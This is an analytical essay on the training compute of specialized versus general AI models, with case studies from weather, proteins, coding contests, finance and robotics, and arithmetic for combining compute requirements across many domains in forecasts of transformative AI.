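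The compute counted for a specialized model also depends on whether the count includes training the general model it was built from. The table of runs lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which covers only its code-heavy training on 5.5 trillion tokens. If that training continued from the general Qwen2.5 model, which was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, the base model adds as much as 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total could then be more than four times the listed figure. A total for an ecosystem would count the base model only once, however many specialized models were built from it.

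These models date from 2023 and 2024, and Barnett's view that adaptation takes negligible compute compared with training the base model fits only one of them well. Giving a model deep knowledge of a large field may take about as much compute as training its base model did.

### Weather

Weather models can forecast well with little training compute. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, a network with only 37 million parameters. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago, then uses its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead. Training took about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP if they ran at 30% of peak speed. GraphCast beat the leading conventional system, a physics simulation run on a supercomputer, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude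 and lead time. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

GraphCast needed so little compute to train largely because of its data. It learned from 39 years of records of the whole atmosphere, which the European forecasting centre had reconstructed by combining old observations with a physical model. GraphCast's FLOP count leaves out the large amount of supercomputer time and the decades of research that went into that reconstruction.

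Next to Grok 4, the runs with usable figures look like this:

| Model | Field | Training compute, FLOP | Main training data | Grok 4 used about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structure | 2 × 10^21 | Measured structures, plus its own predictions | 200,000 times more |
| GraphCast | Weather | 6 × 10^21 | 39 years of reconstructed weather | 80,000 times more |
| AlphaFold 3 | Molecular complexes | 4 × 10^22 | Measured and predicted structures | 12,000 times more |
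| Code Llama-7B | Code, including its base | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2 trillion tokens of general text, then 0.6 trillion mostly of code | 4,500 times more |
| xTrimoPGLM | Protein sequences | 6.2 × 10^23 | 1 trillion tokens of sequence | 800 times more |
| ESM3 | Protein design | 1.07 × 10^24 | 2.78 billion proteins | 470 times more |
| Evo 2 | Genomes | 2.25 × 10^24 | 9.3 trillion letters of DNA | 220 times more |

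Narrow models can take a lot of compute to train. Epoch AI found no biology, audio or game-playing model above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, but it thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, which generate video, probably exceed that level. Training Meta's Movie Gen, a weaker video model, had already taken 1.65 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the table of runs. Video files are large and plentiful online, so a developer can find enough data for a large training run in this one field.

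### Scaling laws within a domain

The compute a developer uses to train a model is only loosely related to the training requirement, which is the effective compute needed to train a model that performs well enough. If the model performs well enough, the compute used is an upper limit on the requirement, because a more careful developer might have needed less. If it doesn't, the requirement is unknown, and the same method might never produce a good enough model.

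One way to extrapolate is to fit a scaling law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly with model size, data and compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven OOMs. The usual form of the curve is

L = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and A and α come from fitting the curve to several runs. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies the method to protein models. Its authors took six finished runs for each way of encoding proteins and estimated the compute spent up to each point where they had measured the loss. They kept only the points with the lowest loss for their compute, and then fitted the curve.

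A forecaster can turn the formula around to get the compute for a target loss:

C = (A / L)^(1/α)

The compute needed to reach a target loss depends heavily on the exponent α. Reaching a loss 30% lower than today's takes about 35 times as much compute if α is 0.1, and about 1,250 times as much if α is 0.05, because halving the exponent squares the multiplier. A modest error in fitting the slope can therefore change the estimated requirement by more than an order of magnitude.

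The curve also assumes that the loss can fall to zero. The loss on proteins can't, because evolution often allows several amino acids in the same position and no model could always predict which one a given species uses. As the loss nears its minimum, the true curve flattens, while the formula predicts continued improvement. The protein study also leaves out the compute for training the encoder that produces its compressed representation of proteins. This is reasonable for comparing later stages, but the resulting figure is too low for a total.

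Researchers disagree about how far protein models are from such a plateau. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, found diminishing returns as models grew and a plateau in the training loss. Their model of 35 million parameters, trained with one pass through a reduced dataset, reached a perplexity comparable to that of ESM-2 with 15 billion and xTrimoPGLM with 100 billion. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among.) By contrast, *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) argues that protein models follow a power law closely and remain undertrained even well past the point where a text model would have had enough training, so larger training runs should improve them a lot.

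Part of this dispute is about what to measure. xTrimoPGLM beats ESM-2 on most benchmark tasks, according to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, so two models with similar perplexity can still differ in usefulness. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the two teams used different data and training methods. Forecasters need a curve relating compute to performance on the task itself, such as the share of designed proteins that work in the laboratory. Each point on that curve requires a training run and a round of experiments, so few people are likely to have the budget to measure it. The loss curve costs less to measure but is the least informative about economic value.

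### Comparisons with one part of the brain

Cotra used the whole brain to estimate the compute for a general model. An older idea is to use one part of it for one function. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this comparison for the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, in a 1998 article on when computers would match the brain. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. So

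1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

Moravec then took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. That is within an order of magnitude of the 10^15 FLOP per second that Cotra started from, although they used very different methods.

The retina is a good choice because people know what it computes and had written programs that do something similar. Neither is true of most of the brain, and Moravec's step from the retina to the whole brain assumes that every gram of brain tissue does about as much computing as a gram of retina. For a specialized model, a forecaster could skip that step and use the 10^9 figure directly. But that figure measures the compute needed to run a model, and a forecast needs the compute used to train it.

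Speech recognition can be used to test estimates of training compute based on the brain. If recognizing speech occupies 1% of the brain, it uses 10^13 FLOP per second on Cotra's figure. Over the 32 years she counts as a lifetime, about 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^22 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models* puts the second version of OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper at about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the estimate is only about ten times too low. But Cotra raised her own lifetime figure by about four orders of magnitude because she expected training from scratch to be less efficient than learning in a brain. The same adjustment here gives 10^26 FLOP, about a thousand times too high, so the estimate depends far more on the adjustment than on the biology.

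Whisper also learned from 680,000 hours of recordings in nearly a hundred languages, or 78 years of continuous sound, far more than a person needs to learn to understand speech. The comparison is possible only where a biological system performs the same function, as the ear and the eye do for hearing and vision. No animal has an organ for predicting the weather ten days ahead or laying out a chip. Cells fold proteins constantly, but they do it through physics and don't predict anything.

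### Compute spent on practice

Some domains let a model create its own training data by practising. In these a forecaster can add up the cost of practice directly:

practice compute = attempts × steps per attempt × options examined per step × FLOP per option

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, used almost all of its training compute to play the games. In a three-day run it played 4.9 million games. If a game lasts about 200 moves, and with 1,600 simulated continuations per move, the network evaluated about 1.6 × 10^12 positions. Each evaluation took around 2 × 10^10 FLOP for a network of that size, so playing the games took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The developers adjusted the parameters using only 1.4 billion positions. Each of these took about three times as much compute as an evaluation, for a total of less than 10^20 FLOP. Applying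 the 6-FLOP rule to the positions the network learned from would therefore have missed more than 99% of the training compute.

Go suits this method unusually well because a few lines of code state the rules exactly and the winner is always clear. Chip layout is harder. AlphaChip practises against quick estimates of wire length and crowding because a full check of a layout takes commercial software many hours, so its score can differ from the chip's real quality. Programming is somewhere in between, since running tests on code takes little compute, but tests catch only some kinds of mistake. The final test of a new drug is whether it works in patients.

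The formula therefore needs another term for the resources used to evaluate each attempt. If a simulation can do the evaluation, a forecaster can add the FLOP it uses to the total. Evaluations that require real-world tests take money and months, and cheaper compute doesn't reduce either.

### When the data run out first

Protein structure is the clearest case of a domain limited by data rather than compute. Measuring a structure, often with X-rays or electron microscopes, is slow. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI counted about 213,000 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, a total growing by 6.5% a year. At that rate the archive takes about 37 years to grow tenfold, while the compute used in the largest general training runs grows tenfold in about 17 months. If a better structure model needed ten times as many measured structures, a forecast based on compute alone would be wrong by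 decades.

Sequences are more plentiful, with about 7 billion known proteins across the main databases in early 2024. This puts a rough ceiling on how much compute a protein language model can use well. ESM3's developers counted 771 billion distinct tokens for 2.78 billion proteins, or about 280 each, so 7 billion proteins would supply about 2 trillion tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with a near-optimal balance between size and data, had about 20 tokens per parameter. If a developer keeps that balance, the best number of parameters is the number of tokens divided by 20. With D for the number of tokens, the counting rule becomes

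C = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D^2

The estimate for 2 trillion tokens is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and ESM3 used 1.07 × 10^24. On this estimate, the largest protein models already use about as much compute as the public data can support.

Developers can exceed this ceiling by training on the data more than once and by using tokens for structure and function as well as sequence, as ESM3's developers did. The ceiling could also be too high, because many known proteins are near copies of one another, so many of the 2 trillion tokens add little information. Serrano and colleagues also found that, for proteins, the best model size grows more slowly than compute, and smaller models would use less compute on the same data.

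Genomes leave more room for larger training runs. NVIDIA, which helped develop Evo 2, reports that the model's dataset has 8.85 trillion letters, so the model went through the data about once. The same formula would allow about 2 × 10^25 FLOP on that dataset, ten times what Evo 2 used, and the largest archives of DNA were growing by 31% a year. But DNA has only four letters, and much of a genome repeats or does little, so trillions of letters of DNA may be less useful for training than trillions of words.

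Training data for weather models is limited because there is only one atmosphere to record. Four snapshots a day for 39 years gives about 57,000 snapshots. Forecasting centres can reconstruct earlier decades, but from sparser observations, and they can add new data only as time passes.

Synthetic data can help when training data is limited, and biology has tried this on a huge scale. A public database contains 214 million structures predicted by AlphaFold, about a thousand for every measured one, and the 2026 protein study trained its models on sequences drawn from it. Training on predictions works when they are accurate and the new model does something different with them. The predictions can't supply facts that AlphaFold never learned, and models trained on them also learn its errors. Epoch AI expects such databases to grow more slowly as opportunities for generating them are used up. Alibaba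 used an earlier coding model to write part of Qwen2.5-Coder's training data. Developers can run generated code and discard programs that fail, which is a much better filter than anyone has for predicted proteins.

Epoch AI's 2026 survey of biology models concluded that the quantity and quality of data seem to limit progress more than compute does. A forecaster who accepts this should estimate when a project in such a domain could afford the compute and when the data will exist, then use the later date. The data date is harder to project, because it could move by decades if a government paid for ten times as many electron microscopes or if a new algorithm learned more from each structure. AlphaFold 2 was such an algorithm. The archive of measured protein structures had grown steadily for almost fifty years, with no sudden increase before AlphaFold 2's result in 2020.

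## Specialists against general models

Most specialized models take far less compute to train than the largest general models. But together they can make transformative AI arrive sooner only if they perform their tasks better than the general models of the same period. Otherwise customers would use the general model, and a forecast about one model would be reasonably accurate.

A general model may outperform specialized ones because skills transfer between domains. A model that has learned to follow a proof may be better at checking a program. Transfer also helps where data is scarce, because a few thousand examples from a field only have to cover what the model doesn't already know. A developer can also spend more on one model that serves every customer than customers in most fields would pay for a model of their own.

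Specialized models may have several advantages over general ones. A general model may have to split its limited parameters among unrelated tasks. Designers can also build the structure of one problem into a specialized network, as DeepMind did when it gave AlphaFold 2 components for reasoning about the distances between amino acids. And language models learn mostly from text, but a lot of valuable data comes in other forms.

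Some simple algebra shows how budget and transfer trade off. Suppose developers spend C FLOP on a general model, and a share f of it goes on material from one field. Let t be the value to that field of a FLOP spent on other material, relative to a FLOP spent on the field itself. For that field, the general model has had the equivalent of

C_field = C × (f + t × (1 − f))

A specialist trained from scratch on the same kind of material leads if it uses more compute than C_field. With equal budgets, it leads whenever t is below 1, which is almost always the case, but budgets are rarely equal. If 0.1% of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP went on legal text, a legal specialist would need more than 5 × 10^23 FLOP to lead even with no transfer. If t were only 1%, it would need 5.5 × 10^24, more than twice the compute used to train Evo 2.

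In a model that learns mainly from text, f and t are both close to zero for genomes, so a small budget is enough for a specialist. If two fields interfere with each other, t can be negative.

Many specialists begin as copies of a general model, so they start with its C_field and add to it. They should beat their base model unless the extra training does damage. Beating the next general model is harder.

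### Competitive programming

OpenAI ran something close to that test. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, compares three of the company's models. The general model o1 learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI adapted it into o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 600 points. Each problem has subtasks that earn partial credit, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The adapted system worked as follows:

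1. OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems.
2. For each subtask, the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs.
3. The model also wrote programs that generated test inputs, and others that rejected invalid ones.
4. Software grouped the candidates that gave identical outputs on every test input.
5. A scoring formula, tuned on earlier contests, ranked the groups and chose which programs to submit.

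The general model o3 was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no contest-specific strategy. For each problem, it wrote about a thousand programs from a single prompt, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most computation to write.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 points, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, random choice of programs | 1807 | 156 |
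| o1-ioi, hand-built strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

CodeForces runs programming contests and rates the entrants. The adapted system's rating was 541 points higher than o1's, with about three-quarters of the gain coming from the hand-built strategy and the rest from extra training. Within about half a year, o3 was rated 510 points above the adapted system, and its IOI score was above the gold threshold of roughly 360. In its reasoning, o3 often wrote a slow, simple program and used it to check the answers of its fast program. This checking did part of the job of OpenAI's hand-built test generator, and according to the paper, it emerged from training without anyone designing it.

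The comparison between o3 and the specialist o1-ioi is uneven. o3 had significantly more training compute than o1, and OpenAI ran it after the contest, whereas o1-ioi competed live. The result is weak evidence of what general training achieves at equal compute, but it does show that a specialist's lead can be short when the next general model is trained with more compute.

Two years later an adapted model outscored every human contestant at the IOI. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, started from two of NVIDIA's general Nemotron models. They collected 22,000 past problems and had another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write worked solutions for training.

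Specialized training helped the small model far more than the large one. With one attempt per problem on the IOI 2025 set, the small model rose from 21.7% of the points to 48.5%. The large model scored 45.5% without specialized training, even though it uses about 18 times as many parameters on each token. Specialized training raised the large model's score only to 50.7%, although it received less extra training than the small model.

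General models still did better on single attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the source of the training examples, scored 55.3%, and the best general model in the comparison, GLM-5.2, scored 66.0%. When Ficek and colleagues retrained the large model on GLM-5.2's solutions, it reached 59.4%. So the specialists learned much of their skill from general models that still outperformed them.

The winning margin came from a procedure called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, software picks ten dissimilar ones to submit, and the scores on each subtask go into the prompt for the next round. On the IOI 2025 problems, specialized training raised the large model's score by about 31 points out of 600, and GenCorrect raised it by another 198. At IOI 2026, a version tuned for the contest scored 535.4 under the same time and submission limits as the contestants, the best of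 whom scored 498.27.

Ficek and colleagues ran the system without the organizers' supervision, on as many as 760 graphics processors. Five later runs of the standard procedure averaged 521.72, so luck doesn't explain the result. But the system competed against teenagers, not against GLM-5.2 with the same procedure and hardware. GLM-5.2's lead on single attempts suggests it might have done at least as well.

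### Mathematics, finance and medicine

Olympiad mathematics followed a similar course, though the comparisons are looser. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and was trained by reinforcement learning on millions of problems. AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model, which suggests extra points and lines for a diagram, with a program that works out what follows from them. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The two systems then solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

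A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI reasoning model each scored 35 on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary English and within the contest's time limits.

The problems differed between the two years, and neither company published its training compute. Gemini had also received extra training on mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions, so it was partly a specialist itself. AlphaProof depended on a version of Gemini to translate its training problems into Lean. Unlike the 2025 models, AlphaProof produced proofs that a computer had checked, which matters to anyone who needs to be sure an answer is right.

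In March 2023 Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained on 569 billion tokens, about half of them from financial documents. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, the same month. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada and JPMorgan compared the two models later that year, and GPT-4 did better on several tests. It correctly answered about 76% of a set of multi-step questions on company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT.

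Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, over a hundred times as much as BloombergGPT. GPT-4's training could therefore match all of BloombergGPT's even if less than 1% of it was useful for finance. Bloomberg's large private archive didn't make up the difference. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) describes the same process in political science. Researchers built ConfliBERT, a model for texts about conflict, when the best general alternative had been trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The newer ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion, including many reports on wars and protests that were not chosen for their subject. The paper concludes that domain-specific pretraining helps less as general models improve.

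Large general models may outperform specialized ones simply because they are larger, so comparisons at the same size are more informative. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with UltraMedical, a medical adaptation in the same model family. UltraMedical did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. The paper's analysis of the network suggests that the extra training put too much weight on the components that respond to jargon, rather than reorganizing the model's knowledge.

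The effect of adaptation seems to depend on a model's size. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), medical training clearly improved models of 7 billion parameters but made one of 24 billion worse. The unadapted 24-billion-parameter model still beat all the smaller ones. The paper's method merges the adapted parameters with those of the original model, which may partly explain the larger model's decline.

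*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found that leading general models beat the specialized ones in experimental science, although a specialist with 397 billion parameters outscored several middling general models. The paper cautions that its comparison doesn't separate specialization from scale, training or how each model was run. Most of the evidence from text-based fields has the same problem, which usually favours general models because they get larger budgets.

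Narrowing the setting can improve performance even without training a new model. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading language models as agents for one domain and then as general agents. Average scores fell by 10% to 30% in the general setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 60% on reasoning tasks. The models had the skills but used them less well in the broader setting. A company that gives a general model a narrow job already gets some of the benefit of a specialist.

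### Robots

The best recent result for specialists comes from robot control. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their robot model on 100 simulated household tasks, such as storing food and hanging pictures, with ten attempts at each. A single policy (the trained network that turns what the robot sees into movements) shared across all the tasks completed 27.20% of the attempts, while a bank of policies, each trained on a subset of the tasks, completed 40.60%.

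Liang and colleagues say this gain reflects both specialization and the choice of the best saved version and execution settings for each task, based on earlier evaluations. On a 50-task subset, the bank contained 25 sets of trained parameters, while the shared policy had one. They don't report the comparison at equal compute, and they mention matched parameter and compute budgets only as a condition for testing designs that combine shared and specialized parts. A shared model given as many parameters and as much training as the whole bank might close some of the gap.

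The specialists also depended on broad training. In a separate experiment on 12 tasks, a policy that started from a general vision-language model completed 13.33% of attempts, compared with 39.72% when it started from a policy pretrained on all 100 tasks. This gain came from transfer between household tasks and was larger than the bank's advantage over the shared policy.

A general model has also become competitive with specialized robot policies. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the leaderboard of RoboDojo-Sim, a simulated test of manipulation. GPT-6 Astra came first, ahead of 40 public robot policies, with an average score of 28.97. The previous leader, DM0.5, had scored 24.90, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had scored 1.13.

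| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 33.36 | 15.77 |
| Precision | 12.65 | 24.82 |
| Long tasks | 21.45 | 33.70 |
| Memory | 43.04 | 47.74 |
| Open | 34.36 | 2.43 |

DM0.5 was ahead in three of the five categories. Astra's overall lead depends on the "open" category, where DM0.5 scored almost nothing. Across the other four, DM0.5 averages 30.51 and Astra 27.63. A factory that needs one precise movement repeated all day would still choose the specialist, while a household robot that meets unfamiliar requests might do better with Astra. Both scores are low, so neither model would be much use yet.

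### The argument that AI must specialize

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 position paper by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, argues that we should expect results like the robot bank's. It proposes that researchers replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with systems that quickly learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and that also learn useful tasks people can't do. It argues that people aren't general either, since even Magnus Carlsen plays chess badly compared with a computer.

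Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has objected that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with real limits on all three, people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Whoever is right about people, the case for specialized models depends on several other premises, which the evidence supports to different degrees.

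The paper draws on biology and economics to argue that limited resources favour specialists. An organism with traits for many environments is rarely the best in any of them, and competition removes firms that aren't good enough. This argument is persuasive when the rivals have similar resources, but BloombergGPT had less than a hundredth of GPT-4's compute, and its focus on finance didn't make up for that. A developer can also copy a trained model at almost no cost, which no organism can do with its abilities, so one budget can serve many niches.

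**Transformative AI doesn't require a model that is best at everything computable.** The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, rules out such a model by showing that all optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But that average includes an enormous number of problems with no pattern, which nobody would pay to solve. The tasks people do for a living share language, arithmetic and planning, and one model can use these skills across many of them. OpenAI found that o3, which overtook o1-ioi in programming contests, also did 22.8% better than o1 at fixing real software faults.

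**Tasks can interfere with one another.** When two tasks pull the same parameters in different directions, learning one makes the model worse at the other, which researchers call negative transfer. The robot bank's lead is consistent with interference, though unequal budgets and the choice of settings could also explain part of it. Specializing has risks too, since extra training on one field made some of the medical models worse even within that field. Interference is probably a real drawback of generality, but nobody has measured it well enough to say how much extra compute it takes to overcome.

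**General models already specialize internally.** Mixture-of-experts models reach their best performance this way, according to the paper. Wang and colleagues found only a partial division of labour in such models, and a single run trains all the experts, so their specialization is not evidence for building separate models. Internal specialization also makes the paper's thesis hard to test. The paper predicts that a general system will lose to a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", but anyone could claim that a general model that won had done so.

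Computer scientists have proved that general planning can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. A specialist handles fewer situations and can avoid the hardest ones. DM0.5's lead over Astra on long tasks is consistent with this. But worst-case results are weak evidence of how hard typical problems are, and o3 did well on contest problems designed to be hard.

**AlphaFold is the paper's best example of specialization working.** No general language model has matched it at predicting protein structures from sequence. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, is still limited to molecular biology but covers far more than proteins, and DeepMind reported that it beat tools designed for particular combinations of molecules. A specialist's ideal scope therefore seems to be wider than a single task, and it may keep widening as compute grows.

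Goldfeder and colleagues also answer an objection based on Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he observed that methods that scale with compute tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. They accept this but distinguish knowledge of a domain from focus on it. They argue that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein model, but that the model will still benefit from focusing on proteins.

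The programming results partly support this. OpenAI's hand-built strategy relied on human knowledge about contests, and o3 made it unnecessary. Focused training more than doubled the small Nemotron's score, but it used solutions from a stronger general model, so the gain came from both that model's breadth and the focused training. The position paper similarly recommends learning generic knowledge from unlabelled data first and adapting quickly afterwards, which is close to what developers do when they adapt a base model.

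### The claim for very small models

Some researchers go further and argue that a specialist model should be as small as its domain allows. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) names such models after monotropism, a theory that describes autistic attention as narrow and intense. Its example is Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million parameters that analyses the bending, stress and fatigue of rotating shafts.

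A program generated 60,000 problems, solved them numerically and kept those whose solutions passed its checks. The resulting data came to 621 million tokens, and one pass through it takes about 10^17 FLOP. On 6,000 problems held back for testing, every answer from the model had the right structure and passed an automated check on its numbers. The model's perplexity was 1.08, close to the minimum of 1.

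This test was weak, for reasons the paper mostly admits:

- The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so they don't show how the model would handle a question in an engineer's own words.
- Much of each answer is standard code and formatting, which is easy to predict and lowers the perplexity.
- No engineer reviewed the answers.
- The model stopped where it should have on only 85% of the most advanced problems.
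- There was no comparison with a general model trained on the same 60,000 problems, or with any other model.

The last gap matters most, because the claim is about which kind of model would perform better. Leitão Filho and colleagues suggest that a model with a billion parameters trained on structural mechanics would outperform a general one with 100 billion, but they present this as a hypothesis. They also offer a formal proposition that a specialist's advantage grows as its domain narrows. The proposition assumes that domains are largely independent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

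Another difficulty is that the answers in the training data came from a conventional program that already solves these problems. An engineer or a general model that can write or run such a program doesn't need to learn beam theory from examples. Mini-Enedina shows that a tiny network can imitate a solver within a narrow range, but a useful specialist would have to do something the solver can't.

### When each side tends to win

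General models tend to beat specialists in fields such as contest programming, mathematics and finance, where people have already written down most of what matters. Specialists can be ahead for a while, but the developers of general models can train on the same text and problems with larger budgets. Automatic scoring doesn't give specialists a lasting advantage either, since OpenAI can run a program to see if it works as easily as a small company can.

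Specialized models have kept their lead where general models have barely learned from the relevant kind of data, or where precision matters more than flexibility. Protein structures and weather are the clearest cases. The lead lasts only until somebody trains a general model on that data or finds that skills transfer unexpectedly well. Such transfer can happen within a single model generation, as it did on RoboDojo-Sim, where GPT-5.5 scored 1.13 and Astra scored 28.97.

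Specialized training helped the small Nemotron and the 7-billion-parameter medical models much more than their larger counterparts. A company that needs a small model, either to cut running costs or to fit it inside a device, therefore has more reason to specialize it than a company that can afford the best general model.

Customers often don't have to choose between a specialist and a general model, because the general model can call the specialist. If it chooses well when to do so, the pair should do at least as well on each task as the better of the two. A general model that overtakes a specialist can stop calling it. Leitão Filho and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a general model picks the specialist to answer each query.

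The robot experiments suggest how good the general model has to be. Liang and colleagues added a coordinator, a general vision-language model that monitors the robot and sends the policy corrections after a failed attempt. With a 27-billion-parameter coordinator, success on the 100 public tasks rose from 40.60% to 45.40%. A memory limit in the competition's hidden tests forced them to use a 2-billion-parameter coordinator instead. That entry scored 32.05%, only about a point more than the team's entry without a coordinator, and the coordinator sometimes interrupted the robot unnecessarily. In such an ecosystem, the specialists' value depends on a fairly capable general model.

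## Adding up compute across many models

An ecosystem would probably include both general models and specialized models in fields such as protein structure and weather, where general models have learned little so far. To predict when it will arrive, a forecaster has to combine the training requirements of many models into one amount of compute and estimate when someone could afford it. The way to combine them depends on how developers would make the models, and the totals can differ by a factor of a hundred between methods.

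### Four ways to combine the requirements

Suppose the economy's cognitive work divides into n domains. Let R_1 be the training requirement of the easiest domain, R_2 that of the next easiest, and so on up to R_n for the hardest.

One possibility is that a model trained for the hardest domain can also do the work of all the others:

total = R_n

Cotra's forecast makes this assumption. It is reasonable where the hard work includes the easy work, since a model that can run a research project can presumably also summarize a paper. But it fails where domains need different data, because a model trained on legal text doesn't learn to forecast the weather, however much compute its developers use.

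If developers train a separate model from scratch for each domain, the requirements add up:

total = R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n

They could instead train one base model with B FLOP and adapt it to each domain, using a_1 FLOP for the easiest, a_2 for the next, and so on:

total = B + a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n

Or the economy might be transformed before AI covers every domain. If the k easiest domains are enough, and developers train each model from scratch, the total is

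total = R_1 + R_2 + … + R_k

This is the most optimistic of the four, because the domains that need the least compute may not be the ones that matter most to the economy.

### A hundred domains

Take 100 domains whose requirements are evenly spaced in orders of magnitude, with the hardest needing 10,000 times as much compute as the easiest. Davidson's 2023 model has a gap of about this size between easy and hard cognitive work. The requirement grows by the same ratio r at each of the 99 steps from one domain to the next:

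r = 10,000^(1/99) ≈ 1.097

Counting down from the hardest domain, each requirement is 1/r times the one above it. This makes the sum a geometric series:

sum ≈ R_n / (1 − 1/r) ≈ 11.3 × R_n

Training all 100 models from scratch takes about 11 times as much compute as training for the hardest domain alone. The ten hardest domains account for 61% of the total. The 50 easiest domains together take about a tenth as much compute as the hardest one, and it takes the 74 easiest to match it.

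The factor of 11 depends on dividing the economy into 100 domains. With ten domains over the same range, the sum would be only 1.6 times the hardest domain's requirement, and with a thousand it would be 109 times. A forecaster can therefore greatly change the total by dividing the same economy more or less finely. The sum is meaningful only if somebody would actually train a separate model for each domain. By that standard, proteins and DNA may be separate domains, but contract law and tax law probably aren't.

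Even spacing is also a simplification. If nearly all the domains were about as hard as the hardest one, the sum would approach 100 times the hardest domain's requirement. If nearly all were easy, the sum would be close to that requirement alone.

### From factors to years

If the compute a project can afford grows g-fold each year, it takes log F / log g years to make up a factor of F. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth of the largest language-model training runs at four to five times a year, though it has limited data on closed models since early 2025. At those rates, the 100 domains give these dates, relative to a single model that covers everything:

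| How developers cover the domains | Compute, with the hardest domain as 1 | Date at fivefold growth | Date at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model does everything | 1 | Same | Same |
| 100 models trained from scratch | 11.3 | 1.5 years later | 1.7 years later |
| A base model that takes as much compute as the hardest domain, plus 100 adaptations at 1% of that each | 2 | 5 months later | 6 months later |
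| The easiest 50 domains, trained from scratch | 0.11 | 1.4 years earlier | 1.6 years earlier |

These figures leave out improvements in algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, the delay caused by the factor of 11 would shrink to about a year.

A slowdown in compute growth would make the choice of method matter more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two companies start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, so within five years they use about 80% of it. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the chip industry. The factor of 11 would take 2.2 years to make up if compute tripled every year, and six years if it grew 1.5-fold. The way models are added up therefore matters less to a forecaster who expects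 transformative AI before the slowdown than to one who expects it afterwards.

### When a shared base model is worth training

A base model saves compute overall if the specialists made from it save more than the base model took to train. Suppose there are N specialists, each of which takes s FLOP to train from scratch or a FLOP to adapt from the base. Training them separately takes N × s, and using a base takes B + N × a, so the base saves compute when

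N > B / (s − a)

Barnett supposes that it costs $1 trillion to automate each task separately, or $999 billion to create general intelligence once as a base and another $1 billion to adapt it to each task. Then B / (s − a) is 999 / 999, or 1, so a single task costs $1 trillion either way and the base is cheaper from the second task onward. Ten tasks would cost $10 trillion separately, but about $1.01 trillion with the base.

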